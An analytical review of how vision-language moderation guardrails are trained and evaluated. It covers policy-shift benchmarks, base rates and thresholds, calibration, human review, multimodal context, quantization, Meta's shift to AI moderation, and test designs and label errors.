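PolicyShiftGuard starts from Qwen2.5-VL and comes in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its training has two stages.

In the first, the model trains on 3,000 examples, each with an image, seven policies and the correct answer. The answer is either "false", or "true" followed by the number of a violated category. Song and colleagues shuffle the order of the policies and change their labels and category numbers from one example to the next. Otherwise, a model could learn that, say, the first policy in the prompt always concerns nudity, and ignore its text. For the 7B model, shuffling raised the average F1 over the two halves from 65.7 to 72.9. But it lowered the Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar policies from 67.2 to 57.5, so shuffling was not enough to make the model follow new rules reliably.

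The second stage uses 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair show the same image, but one contains a policy that blocks it and the other a policy that allows it. Ordinary training would treat these as two separate questions. Song and colleagues add a pair loss, a penalty that depends on both answers at once:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{true} \mid q^{+}) - s(\text{true} \mid q^{-})\,]\big)$$

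Here q⁺ is the prompt with the blocking policy, q⁻ is the prompt with the allowing policy, and s is the model's score for the answer "true", meaning unsafe. The margin m is the smallest gap between the two scores that avoids a penalty. Suppose m is 1 and the model gives "true" a score of 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the allowing one. The gap is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8. If the model rates the picture as less safe under both policies and the two scores rise equally, the penalty stays the same. It falls only if the policy text has a larger effect on the score.

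The training also penalizes a wrong answer to either prompt and naming the wrong category. When Song and colleagues removed the pair loss and kept everything else, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, well below the 72.9 it had after the first stage. Further training on the same pairs therefore made the model worse unless the training compared the two answers directly.

The second stage raised the 7B model's Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. The 3B model's scores hardly changed on either kind of policy.

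### Familiar and held-out policies

The final results, in per cent, were:

| | Familiar: F1 | Familiar: Policy Shift Score | Held-out: accuracy | Held-out: F1 | Held-out: Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 29.0 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
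| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| People | 89.1 | – | 90.0 | 91.1 | – |

On familiar policies, PolicyShiftGuard comes close to the human F1. On held-out policies, F1 falls by about 20 points for the 7B model and 38 for the 3B model. The held-out half is not harder for everyone, since people and Gemini did slightly better on it, although most of the open general models also had a lower F1 there. On familiar policies, the 3B model even has a better Policy Shift Score than the 7B model. An operator who chose the 3B model for its F1 of 85.6 and then wrote its own policy could get a much weaker guardrail than expected.

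Gemini has the higher accuracy and F1 on held-out policies, but PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the higher Policy Shift Score. The most likely explanation is a single unusual rule, similar to the one at the bank. The held-out privacy policy is for an identity verification service and blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. All the privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training data block images that show these documents.

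PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% of the 150 privacy instances right, compared with 92.0% for Gemini. These instances account for 127 of the 7B model's 301 errors on the held-out half. On the remaining 850, its accuracy is about 79.5%, higher than Gemini's 75.9%.

The Policy Shift Score apparently doesn't measure this failure. A policy-flip pair needs two policies that disagree, and the held-out half has only one policy each for privacy, nudity and text in images, so the score for held-out policies presumably rests on the other four categories. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's score of 70.4 is good evidence that it can switch between new rules about, for example, violence or religious symbols, but not that it can follow a rule that reverses what it learned in training.

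Other models besides PolicyShiftGuard fail in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 17.3% of the privacy instances right, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before any moderation training, got 4.7%. Many models seem to treat a moderation policy as a list of what to block, so an operator whose policy lists what to allow should test it with particular care.

PolicyShiftGuard's training carried over to another benchmark. On SafeEditBench, the 7B model scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for its base model. QwenGuard and the reinforcement learning model of Piao and colleagues both scored below that base model, although their training data also included some altered policies. Training on many policies that disagree about the same image may explain the difference, but the three models also differ in their training images and methods.

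Song and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is limited to static images and structured English policies, and the same limits apply to the held-out results. The 12 held-out policies are new to the model, but the same team wrote them with the same format and attributes as the training policies. A marketplace's own rulebook would probably differ more from the training policies.

### Adding and removing rules

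An operator often needs to change one rule and keep the rest. The developers of SingGuard, a guardrail from Ant Group, tested this with 2,000 examples. Each comes with a set of active rules, some of which are irrelevant distractions. In some examples the team removed the rule that the content had broken, in some it added a rule that the content breaks, and in some it did both. *SingGuard* reports the following accuracies, with 500 examples in each row:

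| Change to the rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule forbids content that was allowed | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| The rule against the content disappears | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| The old rule disappears but a new one forbids the content | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Only irrelevant rules are active | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Average | | 64.65% | 74.15% |

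SingGuard outperforms the general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, only on the rows where the correct verdict is "unsafe". It is slightly worse at allowing content that the rules permit, including content whose rule the team had removed. A general tendency to flag more content seems to explain only a small part of SingGuard's advantage, because its recall over the two "unsafe" rows is 66%, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while its false positive rate is 18%, compared with 16%.

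SingGuard missed 43% of the content that a new rule had forbidden. An operator that bans a product by adding a sentence to the prompt can't assume that the model will catch all the listings.

These figures are for SingGuard's slow mode, which checks the active rules one by one in writing before giving a verdict and takes 7.28 seconds per example. A fast mode takes 0.43 seconds and averages 71.95%, and a hybrid that reasons only in uncertain cases takes 0.67 seconds and averages 73.83%. The hybrid therefore provides most of the benefit of reasoning for little extra time.

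Song and colleagues found the opposite for PolicyShiftGuard. A 7B version trained to reason before answering reached an average F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 for the version that answers at once. Reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of a general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but each answer then took 13 seconds. Whether reasoning helps a guardrail follow new rules seems to depend on how its developers trained it.

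Policy length may matter as well. SingGuard's developers observed that the model was more reliable when it checked content against one block of rules at a time than against all of them together. To avoid a separate run for every block, they changed the model's attention so that it processes the image once and keeps the rules from interfering with one another. PolicyShiftBench puts seven policies into every prompt, so some of the errors there may occur because models confuse the policies, not because they misunderstand the relevant one. An operator can test for this by sending its rules separately and comparing the verdicts with those from the combined prompt.

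### Changing the examples instead of the model

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026) described the practical effect of policy changes on vision-language moderation as an open question. The Xiaohongshu study, published two months later, is one of the few to measure the effect of a policy revision on posts from a real platform. The moderators' revised policy added four kinds of exemption, while the posts, which contain text, images and video, stayed the same.

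Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to sort posts into four levels of risk. After the revision, its average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and its average recall from 76.6% to 65.6%. A model that repeated its old verdicts, and had been equally accurate on the changed and unchanged posts, would have gone from 76.6% correct to between 61% and 66%. The fine-tuned model's results are about what one would expect if the revision had barely changed its verdicts.

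Their alternative, CaseLaw, stores the policy in a library of 40,000 posts that people have already judged. It works in three steps:

1. A model called NoteCap turns a new post into a short structured description that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar descriptions in the library.
3. Each of those earlier cases that is similar enough casts a vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.

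Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases, without changing the models. CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%.

This is a strong result, but the comparison gives CaseLaw an advantage. The revision changed a fifth of all labels, so if the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in the library received new labels. The fine-tuned model apparently wasn't retrained on these labels, and doing so might have closed much of the gap. CaseLaw avoids that extra training, but its cases still have to be relabelled when the rules change.

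An editable library alone was also not enough. Class-RAG, an earlier system, retrieves cases from a library too, but passes them to a fine-tuned model for the final decision. Its precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, possibly because what the model had learned under the old policy outweighed the new examples.

The general model without fine-tuning, which received the policy only as text, lost just 4 points of precision. But it had started at about 50%, so it still had the lowest precision of the systems after the revision.

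*Summarize, Judge, Refine* proposes a compromise between these approaches. One model describes the content in words, and a second, text-only model applies the policy to the description. When the policy changes, only the second model has to be retrained. But this works only if the description includes the details relevant to the new policy. If a marketplace bans knives, for example, the second model can't enforce the ban from a description that says only "a kitchen scene."

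CaseLaw has a similar weakness with new subjects. If a marketplace bans a product that has never come up before, the library contains no cases about it. Lu and colleagues send a post to a human moderator when no retrieved case is similar enough, so moderators would have to decide the first listings before the system could handle the rest.

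## Rare violations, thresholds and missing context

A guardrail can do badly on the marketplace even if the photographs look like those in the benchmark and the rules are the same. Its results also depend on how rare violations are, where the operator sets the threshold and what the model receives besides the picture.

### One violation in a thousand uploads

Precision depends on the prevalence of violations, π, as well as on the model's recall, r, and false positive rate, f:

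$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, first on a benchmark where 40% of the images violate the rules and then on a marketplace where one upload in a thousand does:

| | Benchmark | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violating images | 400 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 18 | 29,970 |
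| Precision | 95% | 3% |

The model performs equally well in both columns. But the marketplace has 999 permitted images for every violating one, so the 3% of permitted images that the model wrongly flags far outnumber the violations. For half of its flags to be correct, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. ROC curves, a common way to compare classifiers, make this mistake easy because they plot recall against the false positive rate and look the same at any prevalence.

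Now suppose that a tenth of the marketplace's uploads are in Thai and recall on those falls to 60%. Of the 100 Thai violations, the model misses 40 instead of 10. Overall recall drops only from 90% to 87%, and the total number of flags from 30,870 to 30,840. Staff who watched only the totals would probably not notice that misses in Thai had quadrupled.

A violation rate of one in a thousand is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Enforcement lowers these figures, so violations may be more common among raw uploads.

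Even so, Meta reports in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about 91% of its removals on Facebook are correct, and that it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The 0.1% figure implies a false positive rate some 30 times lower than the one in the example. But 0.1% of 100 billion posts would still be 100 million wrongful removals.

A system can achieve such a low false positive rate by acting only on clear cases, at the cost of missing others. The largest platforms must report error figures for their automated moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025, which cover all kinds of content and not just images:

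| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems miss almost half of the violations. Accuracy counts every harmless post left alone as a correct decision, so a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the marketplace. The figures are a poor basis for ranking the platforms because each platform measured itself, and YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have counted violations differently.

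*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, a study by outside researchers, found a similar pattern. Of 1,000 posts that the service had labelled, 83.7% were harmful, but in a random sample of the live stream, the service had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful posts. Checking only the labelled posts would not have shown how many harmful posts the service missed.

Operators need to know their own prevalence to do this arithmetic, and it is expensive to measure when violations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 marketplace uploads would contain no violations 37% of the time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a cheaper method that has run daily on a live service for over a year. It samples items more often if a model scores them as risky or if many people see them, then corrects for the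 uneven sampling. For example, an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. The method measures the share of user views that go to violating content, not the share of uploads, so violating images that are viewed more often add more to the estimate.

### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, developers run the model on labelled images, calculate the errors at each possible threshold and keep the one that best meets some target, often the highest F1. Because F1 includes precision, the best threshold depends on prevalence. Suppose the model above has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3% at a threshold of 0.5, and 70% and 0.05% at a threshold of 0.9:

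| Threshold | F1 on the benchmark | F1 on the marketplace | Marketplace precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 58% |

A developer who tuned the model on the benchmark would choose a threshold of 0.5. On the marketplace, that threshold would catch 200 more violations per million uploads than 0.9 but raise 29,470 more false alarms. An operator might accept that trade-off for weapons but not for mild swearing.

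The choice of test set can also leave some of a threshold's errors unmeasured. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish text guardrail whose developers changed its thresholds between versions to raise precision, accepting lower recall. The paper reports that the smaller model's precision rose from 97.7% to 98.5% on 520 toxic prompts, and it predicts far fewer false alarms in real use. That may be right, but a test with only toxic prompts can't show how often the guardrail flags harmless text.

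### What a score of 0.8 means

A model is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 violate the policy. A model can rank every violating image above every permitted one and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its scores lie between 0.98 and 1.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's verdicts into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and 80 of them are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

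*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured calibration error in text guardrails. The average error was 14.4% for the best model on users' prompts and 11.4% for the best on chatbot replies. An error above 10% usually counts as poor. Llama Guard and several other models gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence. Newer guardrails and those that take images may be better calibrated, but operators shouldn't assume they are.

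Even a perfectly calibrated model loses its calibration when prevalence changes. If the violating and permitted images each look the same as before, one can correct a score p for the new prevalence π′ by rescaling its odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Violations make up 40% of images on the benchmark but 0.1% on the marketplace, which multiplies those odds by about 0.0015 and lowers the probability of a violation to 0.6%. A marketplace image would need a benchmark score of 0.9985 to have an even chance of being a violation.

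With corrected probabilities, an operator can derive the threshold from the cost of each error:

$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag every image with at least a 10% chance of being a violation. On the marketplace, a 10% chance corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.987. The correction assumes that the model scores violations on the marketplace the same way as those in the benchmark, so it can't fix scores that are too low because the model can't read Thai.

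### Passing doubtful cases to people

With two thresholds, a system can remove images that score above the upper one, allow those below the lower one and send the rest to people. Sending images to people in this way is called abstention, and the share of images that the system decides by itself is its coverage.

The following example uses the same million uploads. It adds the assumption that 120 violating and 5,000 permitted images score between 0.7 and 0.9, and that people always decide correctly:

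| Rule | Sent to people | Coverage | Wrongly removed | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 29,970 | 100 |
| Remove above 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 500 | 300 |
| Remove above 0.9, people decide 0.7–0.9 | 5,120 | 99.5% | 500 | 180 |
| Remove above 0.9, people decide 0.5–0.9 | 29,670 | 97.0% | 500 | 100 |

The last rule misses as few violations as the first and wrongly removes far fewer images. But reviewing more images has diminishing returns. The first 5,120 reviews find one violation for every 43 images, while the next 24,550 find one for every 307. Reviewing the widest band would take about 247 hours at 30 seconds per image. Real reviewers also make mistakes, perhaps more when violations are rare.

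Facebook takes a similar approach. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that its technology estimates how likely a post is to violate a policy, then either acts automatically or selects the post for human review. Posts go to reviewers based on severity and how fast the posts are spreading, as well as the likelihood of a violation.

Abstention only helps with errors made with low confidence. A guardrail that can't process Thai may give a meme with a hateful Thai caption a score of 0.02, and then nobody will review it. This is a practical concern because the text guardrails are overconfident, and because Mohammad and Younis found high confidence scores when misleading text had caused their models to make errors.

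### Captions, conversations and uploaders

Moderation sometimes depends on information that isn't in the image. A photograph of a rooftop is harmless in a property listing, but may be a sign of suicide risk when posted with the caption "I've always wondered what falling feels like". A deployed guardrail often receives only the picture, without the caption, the surrounding page, earlier messages or the account's history. It then has to classify the photograph the same way in both cases, and changing the threshold cannot separate them.

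The rooftop example comes from *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark of 8,187 pairs of English texts and real photographs. For each pair, people judged the image alone, the text alone and the two together as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that refers to something harmful without promoting it, such as a question about a historical atrocity. About a third of the pairs are unsafe.

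With this design, researchers can identify pairs that are unsafe only in combination. Palaskar and colleagues found that five vision-language models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, text and combination were all unsafe, but only 20–55% when both parts were safe and the combination was not. Picking one of the three labels at random would give 33%. The models also tended to rate a safe or borderline pair too harshly if either part looked unsafe alone.

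Some of these errors came from misjudging the image or the text, but in 34% of them the model had judged each correctly by itself, so better image recognition would not fix those. Prompting the models to assess the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 from 45.8 to 54.4 but made almost no difference to the stronger models. On a simpler version of the task, which counted borderline pairs as safe, the best of 17 models had an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91 for people. The strongest of the 17 were GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

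Palaskar and colleagues also found that instructions can act much like a threshold. When they told Gemini 1.5 to be helpful instead of harmless, its refusals of borderline requests fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but its refusals of unsafe ones also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%. The model became more permissive but not much better at telling the two apart. The same change made Qwen2.5-VL-32B worse on both types of request, as it refused more of the borderline ones and fewer of the unsafe ones.

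VLSU gave the models the relevant text, but many deployed systems do not. Other relevant facts may be in neither the picture nor its caption. For example, an intimate photograph looks the same whether or not the person in it agreed to its publication. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a system that detected a fake shop by its unusually low prices and suspicious web address. The shop used a sporting goods company's real logo, so an image guardrail that received only the logo would have had no evidence that the shop was fake.

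### Compression, quantization and drift

Apps usually shrink and compress uploads before they reach a model, and the model's own software usually resizes them again. Direct measurements of how this affects moderation are scarce, but some exist for the related task of detecting AI-generated images. In *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector's accuracy fell from 86.2% on clean images to 64.0% on degraded ones. JPEG compression reduced accuracy the most, while mild blurring and resizing had little effect. Training on clean and degraded versions of the same image raised accuracy on degraded images to 73.1%.

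For most pictures, compression probably harms moderation less than it harms the detection of generated images. Detectors of generated images rely on fine traces that compression destroys, whereas a gun is still recognisable in a poor photograph. Small captions and documents are more vulnerable. Qu and colleagues tested image safety classifiers with random noise and with alterations designed to fool them. Classifiers built on vision-language models held up best, and those that used a large pre-trained model were more robust than small ones trained from scratch. Most of the classifiers were easier to fool with generated images than with web images.

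Operators also compress the models themselves through quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and money. Two studies of text models suggest that 8-bit quantization is usually safe but 4-bit is risky. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and found no measurable loss at 8 bits, including in how reliably the models refused harmful requests. At 4 bits, the loss depended on the model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well models internally separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The separation changed by less than 0.011 at 8 bits but changed unevenly at 4.

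A small average change could still matter on a site where violations are rare. If quantization raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, a summary score might hardly change, but the marketplace would get twice as many false alarms. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold using the quantized model it will run.

Results can also change as uploads change. The usual random split into training and test data hides this because both parts contain old and new items. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) trained classifiers for abusive comments on one period and tested them on a later one. The random split had overstated how well the classifiers would do on future comments, and performance dropped sharply when COVID-19 vocabulary appeared. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026) collected 2,000 memes from Twitter to test detectors over time, but 54% of its full dataset is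 harmful, so the mix of content is closer to a benchmark's than to a live stream's.

Meta's reports show other sources of change. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very short time in the last quarter of 2025. In the same quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, so the content itself may not have changed at all. But it attributes the rise in violent content in the first half of 2026 to real events.

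### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over more of its moderation. The new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People would still write the policies and make the most complex decisions.

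By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Axios reporting cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising Financial Times reporting, adds that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can give the same picture different scores, so any thresholds need checking again after such a switch.

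Meta says its new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules in its latest tests, and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a very different account that employees gave the Guardian in November 2026. The employees said the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that break no rule. They also said some teams had shrunk by half and users found it harder to get errors corrected.

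Both accounts can be true. Suppose people and AI review the same posts and make the following numbers of mistakes (the figures are invented):

| | People | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 700 | −22% |
| Other languages | 100 | 170 | +70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 70% more in the other languages. The same could happen with satire or coded insults if the AI does better on simple cases, which are much more common. Meta's statement gives only averages, which don't rule this out.

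The staff accounts have limits too. The mistakes employees hear about are not a random sample, and they were watching colleagues lose their jobs. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they write that the plan could have benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, if it meets its goals, but they also warn of risks.

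Older figures confirm that Meta's error rates can differ greatly between languages, with some higher than the English rate and others lower. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported reversing 4.1% of its automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate was 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. It was above 4.1% in all 24 languages, presumably because the overall figure also includes accounts, which Meta removes in much larger numbers than posts.

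Twelve languages had a lower rate than English, but the systems didn't necessarily make fewer mistakes in them. Meta can only reverse errors that someone identifies, and Slovenian users, for example, may appeal less often. Meta calls the rate an approximate indicator. The rate also excludes violations that the systems missed, and it predates the systems that Meta began to introduce in 2026.

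## What an evaluation can and cannot reveal

An overall figure such as Meta's 13% is little help to a marketplace that wants to know how a guardrail will handle Thai listings. The marketplace can run its own test, but what it learns will depend on which images it uses, who labels them and how many there are. Five test designs are common:

| Test | Failure it can detect | What it misses | Conclusion it supports |
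|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | The model memorised its training images | Shortcuts, new kinds of image, different rules | It works on more images from the same collection |
| Second benchmark | The model's skill is confined to one collection | The cause of a drop, and anything neither benchmark covers | The skill carries over to at least one other collection |
| Separate scores per slice | The model is weak on a group that somebody named | Groups nobody named, and small differences | It works about this well on this group |
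| Matched pairs | One detail wrongly changes the verdict, or fails to change it | Everything the pairs keep constant, and how often the case arises | The model does or doesn't respond correctly to this detail |
| Sample of the site's own traffic | Errors at the site's real mix and prevalence | Very rare violations and later changes | This version worked this well on this site in this period |

### Held-out images and second benchmarks

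A random held-out split is the cheapest test, because the developer only has to set aside part of a collection it has already labelled. Results from Qu and colleagues show how it can mislead someone who is choosing between models. Besides PerspectiveVision, they trained two other classifiers on the same part of UnsafeBench. Linear probing adds small classifiers to CLIP, and prompt learning adjusts reference lists of numbers for CLIP, as Q16 does. The F1 scores, with a plain average for the outside collections, were:

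| Method | Held-out UnsafeBench images | Five outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.859 | 0.70 |
| Prompt learning | 0.687 | 0.80 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.81 |

Of the three methods, linear probing did best on the held-out images and worst on the outside collections, so an operator who chose by the held-out score would have picked the weakest method for unfamiliar material. Prompt learning's score rose on the outside collections, so some of them were probably easier than UnsafeBench. The change in ranking is therefore better evidence than the size of any rise or fall in score.

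A drop on a second benchmark is also hard to interpret. SafeVision-8B, from Xu and colleagues, scored 92.0% on its own test set, VisionHarm-T, and 71.4% on UnsafeBench, a drop of about 21 points. GPT-4o, which the team did not train, dropped 13 points, from 83.4% to 70.3%. This suggests that UnsafeBench is harder or has labels that are harder to match, and that only the remaining 7 or 8 points of SafeVision's drop reflect its advantage on its own data. The estimate is rough because images that are difficult for one model may not be difficult for the other.

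Two benchmarks can also share a weakness. VisionHarm-T comes from LAION-400M, and the web images in UnsafeBench come from LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same organisation. If the web pages LAION drew on contain few dim phone photos of second-hand goods, neither benchmark will reveal how a model handles them.

### Slices and matched pairs

Overall scores can hide failures in particular languages and categories, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on Nemotron 3.5. SafeVision's 92.0%, for example, is an average over a test set in which 47% of the images show weapons or substance abuse. The model put 93% of those images in the right category, but only 57% of the 72 hateful images. It may have flagged some of the other hateful images under a different category, which counts as a miss under this measure.

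Comparing a model's results across many subsets of data produces false findings. Twelve languages make 66 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about three pairs would appear to differ even if the model treated all languages alike. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of 790 decisions by a multimodal moderation pipeline, counts a gap in flagging rates between languages as real only if it is at least 5 percentage points and passes Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. A Holm correction makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

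This rule limits false alarms but can miss real gaps, so an audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that the model works equally well in each language. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 violations in English and 80 of 100 in Thai. By Fisher's test, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the true catch rates were equal. The gap therefore misses the usual 5% threshold, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

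Matched pairs are more sensitive. Suppose the marketplace makes an English and a Thai version of the same 100 prohibited listings, changing only the words in the picture:

| | Thai version flagged | Thai version missed |
|---|---|---|
| English version flagged | 78 | 12 |
| English version missed | 2 | 8 |

Recall is still 90% in English and 80% in Thai, but 86 of the pairs got the same verdict in both languages, so the difficulty of those listings no longer affects the comparison. In 12 of the 14 pairs with different verdicts, the model caught the English version and missed the Thai one. If language made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

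Pairs can show what causes an error but not how much harm it does. If sellers rarely put words in their pictures, this weakness will affect few listings. Editing may also change more than the tester intended, as it may have when Qu and colleagues turned photographs into oil paintings. Testers can check for this by redrawing some English captions in English and seeing whether the verdicts stay the same.

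### Evidence from a site's own traffic

Of the five designs, only a sample of real uploads, labelled under the site's own policy, tests the site's images, rules and prevalence together. The sample has to include images that the guardrail let through, or the evaluation won't detect misses like those in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*.

Platforms also have records that reveal some errors without any sampling. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, show that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If R is the number of removals that the platform reversed and ε is the share of those reversals that did not correct a real error, the number of wrongful removals, F, satisfies:

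$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R$$

In their example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have broken that promise, unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for another reason, such as goodwill. The minimum holds even if the people who appeal are not typical, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only raise the true number. Similarly, user reports that the platform confirms set a minimum for the number of missed violations.

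The calculation is valid only if the reversals belong to the removals being counted and the second reviewer uses the same evidence and rules as were used in the original decision. Agarwal and colleagues also limit each result to one policy area, market, language, model version and period. Most importantly, a small number of reversals doesn't show that a system works well, because Thai users may not know how to appeal, and reviewers who misread the policy in the same way as the model will uphold its mistakes.

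Because labelling is expensive, researchers also try to predict a model's accuracy from its output on unlabelled images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) explains why this is difficult under distribution shift. A model's confidence may no longer track its accuracy, and several models can agree more often while all are wrong. The paper's method, FRAP, generally predicts accuracy better than earlier methods.

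Ranking models seems to be easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use in new hospitals without labels from those hospitals. The rank correlation with the models' true performance was as high as 0.943, which means that only one pair of neighbouring models was in the wrong order. But the paper calls estimating performance on unlabelled data an open problem. A marketplace might use such a method to decide which guardrails to test first, but not whether any of them is good enough.

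### Errors in the labels

Every score measures agreement with labels, and the labels may be wrong. UnsafeBench reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, a measure of how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the share of label pairs for the same image that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if annotators assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In UnsafeBench, 47% of the final labels are "safe", 31% "unsafe" and 22% neither, which gives a P_e of about 0.37. If individual annotators used the labels in similar proportions, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agreed on roughly two thirds of the images.

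The published labels are more reliable than that, because a third annotator voted on disagreements and the team discarded unclear images. But if 10% of the labels are still wrong, a perfect model would have a measured accuracy of 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the annotators', would score 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). A model could score above 90% only by repeating some of the annotators' errors. It is most likely to repeat them when the same people labelled its training data, as they did for PerspectiveVision.

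Song and colleagues checked the labels in PolicyShiftBench in two ways. Reviewers who could not see the labels matched 88% of them in the half with familiar policies and 90% in the half with held-out policies. When reviewers saw each label and judged whether it was reasonable, they accepted 95% in both halves.

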